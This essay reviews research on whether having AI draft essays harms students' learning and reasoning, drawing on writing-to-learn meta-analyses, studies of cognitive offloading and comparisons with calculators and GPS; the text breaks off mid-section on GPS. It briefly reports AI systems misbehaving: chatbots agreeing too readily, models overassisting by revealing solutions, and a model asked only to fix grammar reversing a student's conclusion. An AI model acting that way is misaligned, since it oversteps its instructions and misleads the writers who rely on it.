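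Speechwriters take over more of the work. In 1796, as George Washington prepared to leave the presidency, he sent Alexander Hamilton a draft of a farewell message that included a text James Madison had written four years earlier. Hamilton wrote a new version, which Washington preferred, edited and published as his Farewell Address. Washington didn't write most of the sentences, but he had decided what he wanted to tell the country, compared versions and changed what he didn't like.

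Ghostwriters often write celebrity memoirs from long interviews. The celebrity supplies the events, and the ghostwriter may decide what they mean. Of these cases, this is the closest to a student with an AI-written essay, because the celebrity can put her name on the book without having worked out what it argues.

Many people have had others write for them and gone on thinking, though nobody measured whether a lifetime of it made them worse at composing. Their situation also differed from a student's. The person writing for them usually had to ask questions. Lysias couldn't write a defense without finding out where his client had been that night, but a chatbot will usually produce something from a one-line prompt. Washington had spent decades writing letters and orders before he relied on Hamilton. Hamilton also got the practice that Washington gave up, whereas nobody gets it when a program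 writes the draft.

### Is AI a different kind of tool?

The list of tools that turned out well is a biased sample. People remember numerals and compilers, but when a skill dies out, eventually nobody is left who would miss it. Citing the psychologist Robert Sternberg, Kelly and Burkell (2025) similarly write in *A new kind of cognitive tool* that students who never develop an ability may not know what they have lost. The record of earlier tools is also mixed. Heavy use of satellite navigation, for instance, is associated with poorer knowledge of one's surroundings. Still, teachers can be too pessimistic. In a mid-1970s survey by the magazine *Mathematics Teacher*, 72% of respondents opposed providing seventh graders with calculators, which are now ordinary classroom equipment. That is a reason to discount alarm about AI somewhat, though we can't tell from it by how much.

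A compiler is also a poor model for a program that writes essays. The 47 FORTRAN statements settled what the program would calculate. Two compilers might translate them into different instructions, but if both worked properly the answers would match, so the compiler chose only things that the programmer didn't care about. A student who types "Write two pages on whether the town should close its main street" has settled little more than the topic and length. ChatGPT has to pick a side, the reasons for it and the objection worth answering, which are the decisions she was supposed to have more time for once a tool wrote the sentences.

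Many compilers also help by stopping with an error message if a program uses a name that the programmer never defined. But ChatGPT may continue past an undefined term, such as "new riders" in the plan for free buses.

A student can make the program behave more like a compiler by giving it her thesis, her evidence, the order of her points and the objection she finds hardest to answer, but she has to work all of that out first. If Galbraith is right that some ideas form only as a writer puts them into sentences, she may need to draft at least some of the text herself to do so.

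Kelly and Burkell, of Western University in Ontario, make the most developed argument that generative AI differs in kind from earlier tools. They draw on the philosopher Richard Heersmink, who describes two ways to divide work between people and tools. A calculator does a small, routine part of a larger task, so a student can concentrate on the rest of the problem. A navigation system does nearly the whole task, and the driver follows instructions. AI can be used either way, to proofread an essay or to write one.

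Kelly and Burkell then ask which abilities a person stops using. They rely on Bloom's taxonomy, a 1956 ranking of educational goals that runs from recalling facts up to analysis, synthesis and evaluation. Arithmetic belongs near the bottom, so giving it up for more time on hard problems looks like a fair trade. Navigation is a more complex ability, and new drivers may never develop it. Writing an essay uses the abilities at the top, which Kelly and Burkell call critical and creative thinking. They regard developing these abilities as a main purpose of education. They therefore think OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was wrong to call ChatGPT "a calculator for words."

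They also reject a compromise that many students would find reasonable, in which the student supplies her own preliminary ideas, has ChatGPT turn them into a draft and edits the style. They say that she skips the stage at which she would have moved her own sentences around, compared them and found something new. They suggest that, cognitively, there may be no substantial difference between her and a student who simply cheats. That seems too strong, because she at least had to come up with some ideas. But it is the right challenge to anyone who thinks students can hand over the sentences without losing some of the thinking.

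The best reply to Kelly and Burkell starts with their own concessions. They accept that the benefits of leaving proofreading to AI may outweigh some loss of spelling, and they think AI could help students as a dialogue partner that challenges their assumptions, although chatbots tend to agree too readily. So the difference in kind depends on what a person asks for, and the same program can act as a calculator for one student and a navigation system for another. People also delegated the higher kinds of thinking long before AI, as Washington did when he had Hamilton restructure his address. Now it costs almost nothing, and a fourteen-year-old can do it. Choosing between two drafts is also a form of evaluation, which Bloom ranked as the highest kind of thinking, though a 2002 revision moved creating above it. Kelly and Burkell answer that a student has to be able to think critically before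 she can judge a program's work, and they want schools to hold off on AI for complex tasks until the later years.

Cash, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Is AI making us stupid?*, distinguish skills, which people learn through practice, from basic cognitive abilities such as working memory and selective attention. Brain training generally makes people better at the training exercises and little else, so basic abilities seem hard to improve, and Cash and colleagues think they may be equally hard to erode. People who lose the skill of writing might then keep most of what they need to relearn it. The paper leaves open whether decades of offloading, or offloading in early childhood, would do more damage, since schooling does seem to change basic abilities a little.

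That reassurance doesn't extend to critical thinking, which is Kelly and Burkell's main worry. They stress that people aren't born with this ability and have to learn it through instruction and practice, which makes it a skill in Cash and colleagues' sense. Cash and colleagues expect that people who hand over such work entirely will fail to develop the skill or will gradually lose it. They expect much less harm when people stay involved, as they did themselves when they used ChatGPT, Copilot and Claude to search for literature and improve the writing of their article, then reviewed and edited the result.

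## The case that it depends on which part is handed over

Some people who write with AI keep certain parts for themselves. *Harnessing LLMs Without Surrendering Control* (2026) describes people who make data stories, which combine charts with a narrative. They let a language model write the code for the charts but wanted to decide the story and its flow themselves. One of them wrote the narrative outline before using the model.

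Kim and Mei have the most explicit theory of where to draw such a line in essays. They divide the work into instrumental and constitutive. Instrumental work includes fixing typos, formatting citations, and smoothing a transition whose meaning the writer has already settled. Constitutive work includes developing an argument by trying to state it, noticing that two claims conflict, and discovering halfway through a draft that one doesn't yet know what one thinks.

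Kim and Mei then sort requests into three kinds. A student who asks for help with the grammar in her own paragraph is delegating instrumentally. If she types "Write an essay arguing that buses should be free," she is delegating indiscriminately, because she hands over the argument, evidence, organization and sentences. If she asks for the weak points in her draft, she is collaborating, and they think she may engage more deeply than she would have alone. The same student might do all three in a week, so they classify the requests rather than the students.

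### Why good intentions may not be enough

Kim and Mei call it "procedural collapse" when a student asks AI for help indiscriminately, has too much to check at once, and settles for an essay that looks complete. She may also have more problems to catch than in her own draft, since the program may have misinterpreted what she meant or added ideas she never considered.

The more common explanation is that students delegate because they judge that thinking takes more effort. Kim and Mei accept that this fits people who are lazy or rushed, but they are interested in the student who means to check everything and loses track of the argument in the third paragraph. Warnings and reminders to reflect depend on self-control, which is weakest in adolescents and other people who most need the help. If Kim and Mei are right, that student would do better with a program that gave her an outline to revise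 before it wrote any prose.

Kim and Mei predict that engagement falls as the load rises, "regardless of motivation or intention." Only that last phrase distinguishes overload from a choice not to check, because a student who decides whether checking is worth the effort would also check less when it gets harder. Researchers could give some students a complete draft and others the same draft in stages, and promise half of each group a bonus for every planted error they find. If students skip checking by choice, the bonus should get them to check the complete draft. If they are overloaded, the bonus should do little, and getting the draft in stages should help.

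The closest experiments offer some support to each side, though none involved essays. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave people reasoning puzzles and an optional chatbot that they had secretly set to be right on some puzzles and wrong on others. These people's accuracy was 25 percentage points higher than that of people without a chatbot when the chatbot was right, and 15 points lower when it was wrong. Paying people for correct answers and giving them feedback reduced the problem but didn't remove it. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), a bonus for accuracy didn't reduce overreliance on AI. In *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025), bonuses aimed at the cases where human judgment adds the most did reduce it, but people found the work more demanding and completed fewer tasks.

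So motivation matters, but paying people doesn't reliably fix the problem. This doesn't fully support Kim and Mei, because people accepted wrong answers even to puzzles, where the answer is short and there is no thesis or structure to keep in mind. Shaw and Nave found that people who trusted AI more accepted wrong answers more often, which neither laziness nor overload explains.

### Effort that teaches and effort that doesn't

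Learning research supports the idea that the right amount of help varies. The psychologists Robert and Elizabeth Bjork use the term "desirable difficulties" for effort that slows practice but makes what is learned last longer. *Desirable Difficulties in Theory and Practice* (Bjork and Bjork, 2020) distinguishes how well someone has learned a thing (storage strength) from how easily it comes to mind right now (retrieval strength). The more easily it comes to mind, the less a person gains by going over it again. A student who has just read ChatGPT's outline will find it easy to reproduce, and may mistake that ease for learning. If she has to reconstruct the outline two weeks later, she will do worse but gain more.

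Bjork and Bjork also stress the word "desirable." Many difficulties teach nothing, and a difficulty helps only if the learner knows enough to overcome it. A student who has never seen a good argumentative essay may learn nothing from spending two hours trying to write one.

John Sweller's cognitive load theory explains why. A beginner who tries to solve a problem spends most of her working memory searching for the next step, which leaves little for learning the pattern. A worked example, which shows a problem and its full solution, removes the search. *The Effect of Worked Examples When Learning to Write Essays* (Kyun, Kalyuga and Sweller, 2013) reports three experiments that tested this with Korean university students in English literature. Half of the students answered essay questions. The other half studied model answers to the same questions and then answered similar ones. The students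 in each experiment knew less than those in the one before, and the model answers helped more the less the students knew.

Kyun's students had to write their own answer after reading each model answer, so this result doesn't show that students benefit from having ChatGPT write their essays. *From Answer Generators to Reasoning Facilitators* (2026) adds, citing earlier research on worked examples, that people learn from a full solution only if they explain to themselves the reason for each step. A student who submits ChatGPT's essay skips both the writing and the explaining.

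Experienced writers may need the opposite treatment. Kalyuga, in *Expertise Reversal Effect and its Instructional Implications*, explains that support which reduces the load on a beginner's working memory may not help more knowledgeable learners, and can even set them back. A college senior who has written forty essays already knows what a counterargument paragraph looks like. Giving her another one to read teaches her little and takes away the chance to write one from memory, the kind of effort Bjork and Bjork recommend.

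Sweller thinks a finished text lightens the load on a beginner, while Kim and Mei think it overloads her. I think both can be right, because the tasks differ. A student studying her teacher's model answer can assume it is good and ask how it works. A student with an AI draft of her own essay also has to decide whether it is true, whether it is good and whether she agrees with it.

Education researchers call the problem of when to give help and when to withhold it the "assistance dilemma." Kenneth Koedinger and Vincent Aleven, who introduced the term in work on tutoring software, think neither approach is always better. LearnLab's *Assistance dilemma* quotes them as saying that the best level of help depends on the goal and on what the student already knows relative to it. According to research reviewed in *Examining Variation in How Guided AI Tutors Resolve Student Impasses* (2026), a tutor's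 explanation works best after the student has got stuck, although confusion that lasts too long turns into frustration. This suggests that the student writing about buses would have learned more from a remark about people who used to walk if she had heard it after stopping at her sentence about drivers, rather than before she began.

*More AI Assistance Reduces Cognitive Engagement* (Chen, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) studied note-taking, a task close to writing. Thirty people took notes on short lectures with three levels of AI help. They scored best on a later test when the program gave them short summaries to build notes from, and worst when it gave them finished notes, though they liked the finished notes most. The test measured how much they remembered of the lectures, not how well they could take notes alone.

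### Four requests about free buses

The student with the free-bus essay could ask for help in at least four ways, and it isn't always obvious how to class them.

The easiest case is a writer who has AI fix the commas in a finished draft. She has already done the thinking, and she loses at most some practice in punctuation. For someone learning English, though, punctuation and grammar may be what they are trying to learn.

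Reordering paragraphs can mean deciding which claims they support, though it sounds just as mechanical. When she found that most new riders used to walk, her paragraph on fares came to support a claim about poverty instead of one about traffic. She makes the decision herself if she tells the program to move that paragraph to the end, but if she asks for the best order, the program decides which claims support which.

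Asking for counterarguments is Kim and Mei's collaborative case. The program might ask why the city shouldn't give free passes to people without much money and leave her to answer, or it might answer for her. In *AI Assistants Overassist*, Teo, Jain and colleagues (2026) had language models and 50 people act as teachers watching a simulated student reason through brain teasers. Without knowing how the attempt would end, the models stepped in 94% of the time, on average about a quarter of the way through. People stepped in 74% of the time, about three quarters of the way through. The models also gave away the full solution more often (14% of their messages, against 5%). Since the student was a language model, the experiment shows how these programs tend to help, but not how their help affects people. A writer who wants only the objection should probably tell the program that.

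Of the four requests, asking the AI to produce the thesis takes away the most thinking, because everything she found out about the walkers came from having to defend a claim she had chosen.

### Can a writer tell which part matters?

Sorting the work this way is difficult because she has to do it before she knows what the work will teach her. Her plan seemed complete, so she would have called the wording of her paragraph on fares instrumental, but working out that wording exposed the fault. People are also poor judges of what teaches them, as Bjork and Bjork warn and Chen's note-takers illustrate.

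She could instead decide by timing, and hand over a paragraph only after writing a version of it. Kim and Mei's example of safe delegation, grammar help on a paragraph the writer composed, meets this rule. The rule would have prevented her mistake about drivers. But it forbids giving an AI a detailed plan and asking for prose, which many people would like to do, and which may be harmless for those who get their best ideas while making notes.

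Researchers also don't agree on which parts of writing can be handed over without handing over the thinking. Hossain's questionnaire classifies outlining and summarizing as "Instrumental" uses, on the grounds that they are mechanical and don't involve delegating ideas. But most of the people Bereiter and colleagues studied had settled on their essay's main point by the end of planning, so a student who asks AI for an outline may be handing over the idea.

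Wording and ideas are also hard to separate once a program starts editing. For *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), Abdulhai, White and colleagues had three AI models revise 86 student essays on self-driving cars from 2021, before ChatGPT existed. One student had concluded that America might not be ready for the cars because "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons." Claude Haiku, told to fix only the grammar, reversed this to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits."

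Abdulhai and colleagues also measured how much each essay's meaning changed, using software that places similar texts close together. When students revised their own essays, the changes were small and went in different directions. The changes the models made were larger and mostly went in the same direction, even when the models were told to make minimal edits. This measure also reflects style, so it probably exaggerates how much the arguments changed. The models were small, fast ones from 2025, and newer ones may follow such instructions better. Still, a writer who asks an AI only to fix punctuation should check that it hasn't changed her conclusion.

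Another experiment in the same paper gives more support to the idea that the kind of use matters. Abdulhai and colleagues randomly gave 55 of 100 people access to a chatbot for an essay on whether money leads to happiness. People who had the chatbot generate much of their text took a neutral position 69% more often than people without access. Those who used it mainly for information or advice, or hardly at all, wrote essays similar to those written without access. But participants chose how to use the chatbot, so those who relied on it less may have been more committed to their opinions to begin with.

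### What the view predicts

The claim that the effect depends on which part is handed over can explain any result after the fact. If a group of students gets worse at writing, someone can always say they gave the AI the part that exercises thinking. *The Crutch or the Ceiling* (2026), a study of English learners, comes close to this kind of explanation. It concludes that students probably learned most when the AI function they used matched their ability, but it didn't measure what they learned.

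In *Profiling Cognitive Offloading in LLM-mediated Synthesis Writing*, Poquet, Nanduri and colleagues (2026) studied 97 university students who could use a chatbot while writing an essay that combined two opposing texts. They classified each request to the chatbot by whether the student was directing the work. "Write me a 300-word synthesis" counted as passive, while "Move last paragraph to the beginning" counted as active. One group averaged 12.9 requests, directed 36% of them and wrote only 24% of their essays themselves. Another averaged 5.5 requests, directed 4% and wrote 61%. If what matters is who does the thinking, the second group should worry a teacher more, even though the first made more requests and used more AI text. Poquet and colleagues didn't test which group learned more.

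A proper test would randomly assign students to use AI in different ways, or not at all, for a term, and then have everyone write alone on a new question. If the effect depends on which part is handed over, students who drafted for themselves and used AI only to fix their commas should do as well as students who never used it. Students who had AI write whole essays should do worse. Those who asked it for objections and answered them without help should do at least as well as those who worked alone. Beginners should gain from studying an AI essay before writing their own, while practiced writers should gain little or nothing. Lira and colleagues' cover-letter experiments test part of this.

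The view that the effect depends on which part of the writing is handed over would be wrong if students who used AI only to fix commas fell as far behind as those who had it write their essays. In that case, the people who distrust all AI help would have a point. The view would also be wrong if the students who had AI write their essays kept up with everyone else, because there would be no loss to explain.

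## Does writing improve thinking?

People who let AI do their drafting can lose only the benefits they would have gained from drafting, so it matters how much people gain from writing without AI. Most of the evidence comes from research on writing-to-learn, which uses writing tasks to teach a subject rather than to teach writing. For example, a biology teacher might have half her students explain photosynthesis in writing while the other half fill in a worksheet, then give everyone the same test.

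For years, research results didn't match writing teachers' enthusiasm. *Trends in Research on Writing as a Learning Activity* (Klein and Boscolo, 2016) describes two early reviews. In 1984, Arthur Applebee found only a modest number of studies, with conflicting results. In 1993, John Ackerman found that essay writing beat other activities in only half of the studies he reviewed. He called writing as a means of learning "at best an argument yet to be made."

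### A small average gain

A later meta-analysis, *The effects of school-based writing-to-learn interventions on academic achievement* (Bangert-Drowns, Hurley and Wilkinson, 2004), combined the results of 48 programs into one average. In each program, researchers compared the grades or test scores of students who had lessons with extra writing and students who had conventional lessons, according to Viechtbauer's notes to a public copy of the data. The students who wrote more did better by about 0.2 standard deviations on average. The gain was larger in programs that lasted longer and in programs with metacognitive prompts, which ask students to reflect on their own learning, for instance by writing down what still confuses them. It was smaller in grades 6 to 8 and, surprisingly, when the assignments were longer.

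Graham, Kiuhara and MacKay's *The Effects of Writing on Learning in Science, Social Studies, and Mathematics* (2020) combined 56 studies of 6,235 elementary and secondary students. It used stricter rules, leaving out studies that relied on school grades or didn't make sure both groups covered similar content for a similar length of time. The average gain was 0.30 (95% confidence interval 0.20 to 0.41), according to Clearing House Unterricht's *Learning through writing* (2023), a review for teachers from the Technical University of Munich.

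On a history test with a standard deviation of 10 points, a gain of 0.30 standard deviations is 3 points. The average student in a class that also writes about the material would score higher than about 62% of an ordinary class. But the two classes' scores would overlap so much that a random student from the writing class would outscore a random student from the ordinary class only about 58% of the time.

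An effect of 0.30 is respectable for something so inexpensive. In *The Writing Effect*, the education writer Natalie Wexler notes that it counts as large in education, where big improvements are hard to achieve. She also notes that in 18% of the 56 studies, the students who wrote learned less than the others.

The true average may be below 0.30. The 31 studies that assigned students at random averaged 0.21, according to Clearing House Unterricht's *Individual findings of the meta-analysis at a glance* (2023). The other 25 averaged 0.42. Graham and colleagues found no statistically significant link between a study's quality and its result, so the gap may be due to chance, but 0.21 is the safer figure.

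Some of the most impressive results come from very few classes. In a 2004 study that the Munich reviewers describe, 73 tenth graders in four classes wrote a textbook article explaining biotechnology to younger students. Two of the classes then wrote a newspaper article on the same topic, while the other two copied from the board or did worksheets. Eight weeks later, the classes that wrote both articles were 1.09 standard deviations ahead. With only two classes in each group, one unusually good class or teacher could explain much of the difference.

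The kind of test seems to matter too. Students who wrote scored 0.38 higher on open-ended tests but only 0.10 higher on multiple-choice tests, a gap small enough to be chance. Writing also gives students practice in putting answers into words, which multiple-choice tests don't measure. Klein and Boscolo warn that writing programs look more effective when the test resembles the writing task.

Metacognitive prompts appear to help. Programs that used them averaged 0.40, and programs without them averaged 0.15. This difference was also not statistically significant, but the 2004 meta-analysis found the same pattern, which makes it easier to believe.

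*Science Writing Interventions and Student Achievement*, a newer meta-analysis presented as a conference poster in April 2026, combines 10 experiments with 3,255 students and finds a much larger average gain of 0.73. But it counts gains in writing as well as science, so part of that average may only show that students who practice writing get better at writing.

### Students remember what they write about

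These averages combine results from worksheets, journals and essays. In *How Writing Shapes Thinking*, Langer and Applebee (1987) compared several of these tasks directly in experiments with ninth and eleventh graders.

In one experiment, 208 students read a passage from a social studies textbook. One group then studied it in their usual way, while the other three took notes, answered 20 short questions or wrote an essay defending an interpretation. Four weeks later, all four groups did about equally well on a multiple-choice test. The students who had studied as usual did best at writing down whatever they associated with the passage's key concepts. The essay writers did better than the usual-study group only when the test was to write another essay, and the students who had answered questions did about as well as the essay writers on that test.

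In the next experiment, Langer and Applebee divided one passage into 81 points and the other into 50. They then checked which points each student had mentioned while studying and which the student recalled a day later. Students recalled 38% of the points they had written about and 5% of the points they hadn't. Essay writers recalled about half of the points they had used, compared with 39% for summary writers and 29% for students who had answered questions.

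However, the essay writers used only 15% of the points in the passage, compared with 26% for the students who answered questions. Multiplying the shares shows that each group wrote about and then remembered about 8% of the passage. The essay writers' clearest advantage was in seeing how the points fit together. The next day, eight of the 11 essay writers captured the overall sense of the passage well, compared with five of the 17 students who had answered questions, though these groups are tiny. Students may also choose to write about the points they find easiest to remember, so writing probably doesn't explain the whole gap between 38% and 5%.

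Eight other students thought aloud as they worked. A boy answering questions searched for each answer, copied it out and moved on. Students writing summaries followed the order of the paragraphs in the passage. Students writing essays went back to the passage mainly to check or support their own points. One of them, Jill, was explaining why American industry grew. She started with supply and demand, found it "too confusing" and wrote about natural resources instead.

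Jill's decision is a problem for the view that drafting forces people to think. Like the student writing about free buses, she had discovered a gap in her understanding, but she avoided it by changing the subject.

The benefit of writing also depended on how hard the material was. With an easy passage about postwar Russia, students who only read learned about as much as those who wrote. With a harder passage about industrial growth, students who only read did no better on a measure of topic knowledge than students who had never seen the passage, while those who wrote essays did far better than both groups.

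### Why writing sometimes works

In *Reopening inquiry into cognitive processes in writing-to-learn*, Klein (1999) sorted psychologists' explanations of how writing could help people learn into four groups.

1. Writers form new ideas as they put words together. The British educator James Britton called this happening "at the point of utterance," and it resembles Galbraith's theory of ideas that form in the sentence.
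2. Writers put ideas on the page, reread them and draw new conclusions, as the student with the free buses did.
3. The type of text calls for certain connections. A comparison needs similarities and differences, and an argument needs reasons and replies to objections.
4. Writers set goals for their readers and have to solve problems of content to reach them, as in Bereiter and Scardamalia's knowledge-transforming.

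Several of these explanations can be true at once. In 1999, Klein thought that research supported the third and gave the others only tentative or indirect support.

Since then, the third explanation has become harder to defend in its simple form. If learning depended mainly on the type of text, argumentative essays should regularly teach more than summaries or short answers. But according to Klein and Boscolo, a 2013 meta-analysis found no differences between such tasks on most measures of reading comprehension. Students also learn different amounts from writing the same type of text. When Klein and two colleagues had students write analogies, those who compared the features of the two things learned more than those who didn't. That may be because better students made more comparisons anyway. But when researchers taught students to set goals, organize their ideas and check their own understanding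 as they write, the students learned more from writing.

Klein and Boscolo conclude that nothing in written text itself guarantees learning, and that the result depends on the writer's goals and strategies. This conflicts with Emig's view that writing's own features make it a unique way to learn.

It also means that what a student loses by having ChatGPT write her essay depends on the essay she would have written herself, which may have been a list of whatever came to mind. Kim and Mei cite the same research to support their distinction between instrumental and constitutive work.

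### Does practice carry over to other subjects?

The gains above are mostly in knowledge of the topic a student wrote about. Graham and colleagues found the largest gains, 0.45, on tests that asked students to apply what they had learned, but only within the same subject. People who worry about AI are usually less concerned with what a student knows about one topic than with how well she reasons about everything else. Writing would improve that reasoning only if its benefits transferred to other subjects.

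Literacy and schooling nearly always come together, so researchers find it hard to tell whether writing or school changes how people reason. In the 1970s the psychologists Sylvia Scribner and Michael Cole studied the Vai of Liberia, who have had their own script since the nineteenth century. Vai men usually learned it from a friend or relative and used it for letters and personal records. Some Vai had learned to read the Qur'an in Arabic, some had gone to English-language schools, and many couldn't read at all. Scribner and Cole could therefore compare unschooled people who could write with unschooled people who couldn't.

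*The Psychology of Literacy* (1981) reports how people from all these groups did at sorting objects, remembering words and solving logical puzzles. The men who could write Vai did no better than those who couldn't on most of the general reasoning tasks. Schooling made a difference, especially to how well people could explain their answers. Writing Vai helped with narrower skills. For example, the men who wrote it were better at explaining a board game to someone who didn't have the game in front of them, which is much like writing a letter that has to make sense to someone who isn't there.

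The study is strong evidence against the idea that learning to write improves reasoning by itself. It is weaker evidence about essays, because few Vai used the script to build a long argument or answer an opponent. The study also didn't randomly assign people to learn the script, but one might expect this to make literacy look more beneficial, since the men who chose to learn it were probably among the more curious.

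Studies of university students come closer to the kind of writing people now hand to AI. Richard Arum and Josipa Roksa followed more than 2,000 American students for *Academically Adrift* (2011) and found that many improved little in critical thinking during their first three semesters. Inside Higher Ed reports that the students who wrote the most were an exception, but that researchers are less sure which kinds of writing assignment help. The critical thinking test had students read documents and write a response, so writing practice may have raised their scores without improving their reasoning. Students who choose courses with a lot of writing may also be more ambitious to begin with.

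Ian Quitadamo and Martha Kurtz avoided the first of these problems in a 2007 study of biology courses for students majoring in other subjects. Some sections replaced their weekly quizzes with essays, and everyone took a standardized multiple-choice test of critical thinking at the start and end of the term. Scores rose in the sections that wrote essays but not in the others. This is probably the best evidence here that writing practice can improve reasoning beyond the topic students write about. But the students wrote the essays in small groups, so some of the improvement may have come from arguing with each other.

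*Writing-to-Learn in Secondary Science Classes* reports that students in grades 6 to 11 got better at scientific argument during eight weeks of short reflective tasks and longer argumentative ones. Scientific argument is a skill rather than a set of facts, but it is close to what the students had practiced. An experiment that could settle whether writing improves thinking more broadly would have some students write essays about a subject such as history for a year, then test whether they reason better about another, such as medicine, without writing.

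### Other exercises that may do the same work

Most of these studies compare writing with ordinary lessons or with rereading, so they show that writing is better than doing something easy. But the argument against outsourcing writing to AI depends on writing offering something that other demanding exercises don't.

Recalling a text from memory can rival writing as a way to learn facts and concepts. In a 2011 experiment by Jeffrey Karpicke and Janell Blunt, published in *Science*, 80 college students studied a short science text. Some read it once and some read it several times. Others drew a concept map, a diagram that links the ideas in a text, with the text in front of them. The last group put the text away, typed everything they could remember, reread it and tried again. A week later, this group answered about 50% more questions correctly than the students who had drawn concept maps, and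 it also did better on questions that required an inference. Yet the recall group had expected to remember less than the other groups expected to.

Karpicke and Blunt didn't include essays, so their experiment doesn't show whether recall works better than writing an essay. Wexler points out that the recall exercise was partly a writing task. But the students typed out what they remembered and didn't compose an argument, so their gains didn't come from the kinds of work that Flower, Hayes and Galbraith describe.

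Recall isn't always better, because students have to be able to remember the material. The same researchers later tried the exercise with fourth graders, who could recall only 7% of the concepts they had read about, compared with 64% for the college students. The fourth graders did much better with more support, for example when they had to write less. Wexler thinks writing may sometimes reduce learning for the same reason, because spelling and choosing words use up a child's working memory.

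Explaining something aloud may work at least as well as explaining it in writing. In a 2016 study by Vincent Hoogerheide and colleagues, students who explained a text on video to an imaginary learner did better on a later test than students who had reread it, but students who did this in writing did not. This may be because talking to a camera makes people more aware of an audience, though that is a guess.

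Discussion can also provide much of the benefit of writing. Klein and Boscolo cite a 2004 study by Léonard Rivard in which low achievers in science learned more from discussing explanations with classmates, while high achievers learned more from writing them. Langer and Applebee did not try to separate the effect of writing from the effect of thinking hard about the material, and they suspected that the two were inseparable. They accepted that a class discussion can get students to think just as hard, but argued that writing is easier for teachers to organize and involves every student, including those who would stay silent in a discussion.

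The first premise of the argument against outsourcing was that drafting leads writers to structure and combine ideas in ways they would not have managed otherwise. There is fairly good evidence for the weaker claim that people who write about a subject usually learn it a little better than people who only read about it. The gains tend to be larger for the parts they wrote about, and when the material is hard and the task makes them question what they understand. There is much less evidence that writing is necessary for these gains, because recall, explanation and discussion all produce some of them, and few researchers have compared these methods with essays.

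The premise is about thinking, but most of these studies tested what students knew afterward. Baaijen (2012), in *The development of understanding through writing*, points out that theories of discovery are about the writer's own growing sense of how her ideas fit together, which may not affect her test scores at all. A writer could improve her argument about buses a lot by drafting for an afternoon and still score no higher on a quiz about buses. So small average gains on tests don't refute the premise, and they support it only weakly.

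A student who lets AI write one essay about free buses probably gives up a modest amount of knowledge about the subject, and could get much of it back by arguing about it with a friend. The larger fear is what years of this would do to her reasoning. Studies that last a few weeks or a term can't measure that, but the little evidence on whether reasoning skills transfer suggests that she would mainly lose the particular kinds of reasoning that her essays had made her practice.

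## What other tools did to the skills they took over

If a student who stops writing essays mainly loses the kinds of reasoning that essays made her practice, it helps to know how much people lost when earlier tools took over their skills. Researchers have studied this for calculators, GPS, search engines, word processors, keyboards, autopilots and, recently, medical AI. Some of the most reassuring results come from people who kept practicing the skill while they had the tool.

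### Calculators

Researchers have run more experiments on calculators than on the other tools. Hembree's *Model for meta-analysis of research in education* (1984) combined 79 reports on calculators in schools, and he published the results with his adviser, Donald Dessart, in 1986. Dessart also supervised Ellington's *Effects of hand-held calculators on precollege students in mathematics classes* (2000), an update that combined 53 newer studies and was published as an article in 2003.

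*Improving Mathematics in Key Stages Two and Three* (Hodgen, Foster and colleagues, 2018) compares two analyses of how students perform after learning with calculators. Both analyses separated tests that allowed calculators from tests that banned them. When calculators were allowed, students who had learned with them did better at calculation than other students, by 0.64 standard deviations in the older analysis and 0.32 in the newer one. When calculators were banned, the differences were 0.14 and -0.02, so the students who had learned with them did about as well as the others. They also got slightly better at solving problems, by about 0.2 standard deviations in both analyses, which fits Whitehead's idea that sparing people routine work leaves them more attention for the rest.

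The older analysis found one exception, in fourth grade, where students who had used calculators did worse on paper by 0.15 standard deviations across seven studies. Ellington's summary doesn't mention this exception. She found that calculators neither helped nor hurt the paper-and-pencil skills of average students up to eighth grade, and that they helped weaker students. The fourth-grade result could be due to chance, or it could occur because many children that age are still learning to multiply and divide.

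An experiment with third graders supports the second explanation. Vanderbilt University's *Calculator + math skills = A-OK* (2008) describes how Bethany Rittle-Johnson and Alexander Kmicikewycz had some children spend a class period working out multiplication problems themselves while others read the answers off a calculator. The calculator group got through more problems and made fewer errors. On a later test, children who had known few multiplication facts at the start did worse if they had used the calculator, but it made no difference for children who already knew some. One class period is very short, but the result fits the idea that practice matters most while a skill is still forming.

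The studies that Hembree and Ellington combined mostly added calculators to ordinary math lessons, so the students were still learning to calculate by hand. Most also tested students right after the lessons, and Hodgen and colleagues found too few studies of what students remembered later to draw any conclusion. The evidence therefore shows that children can learn arithmetic while using calculators, but not what would happen if they only used calculators.

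Schools can use calculators to teach arithmetic. In an English project that Hodgen and colleagues describe, children had calculators throughout primary school, but their teachers also taught them to break numbers apart in their heads and expected them to decide when a calculator was worth using. In a follow-up study, these children were more fluent at arithmetic than children from other schools and used calculators less. Schools that volunteer for such a project may have unusually keen teachers, so the calculators may not explain the difference.

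The results over a longer period are worse. *Declines in Numeracy Skill among University Students* (LeFevre, Douglas and Wylie, 2017) reports that students' speed and accuracy on problems like 34 + 17 fell by 25 to 40% in about 20 years. Given 48 ÷ 6, students remembered the answer only about 40% of the time. Otherwise they repeatedly subtracted 6, built up from 6 × 6 or guessed. They understood division, but doing it took effort.

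LeFevre and colleagues mainly blame the Canadian curriculum, which in the late 1990s began to cover more topics and left less time for practicing arithmetic. They suspect calculators too, because fluency was correlated with when students said they had started using one. That is weak evidence, since it relies on adults' memories of childhood and since children who struggle with math may get a calculator sooner.

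Most adults hardly notice this loss, but students who need arithmetic to learn something harder do. LeFevre and colleagues, who teach statistics to psychology students, found that discomfort with simple sums got in the way of the ideas they were trying to explain. In University Affairs' *Big drop in math skills of entering students*, the psychologist Brenda Smith-Chant says many students leave psychology because it requires a statistics course. The British government also thought children had become too dependent on calculators, and from 2014 it banned the devices from England's national math tests for 11-year-olds, according to the news report *Calculators 'a plus' for young mathematicians after all*.

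### GPS

In several experiments, people who followed a GPS along a route learned less about it than people who used a map or had walked it with a guide. Dahmani and Bohbot (2020), who cite these experiments in *Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation*, wanted to know whether years of following a GPS also make people worse at finding their way without help.

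Dahmani and Bohbot tested 50 regular drivers in Montreal, aged 19 to 35, on two mazes in a video game. In one, 12 paths lead out from a central platform, with mountains, trees and pyramids in the distance. The player sees two neighboring paths at a time and has to learn which one has an object at the end. She can memorize a rule, such as "go left when I see the pyramids," or learn where the right path lies in relation to the landmarks. The researchers then pair the paths differently. The object may now be on the right, so following the rule would take her the wrong way, but someone who learned the layout can still find it. The researchers think GPS instructions get people used to following such rules.

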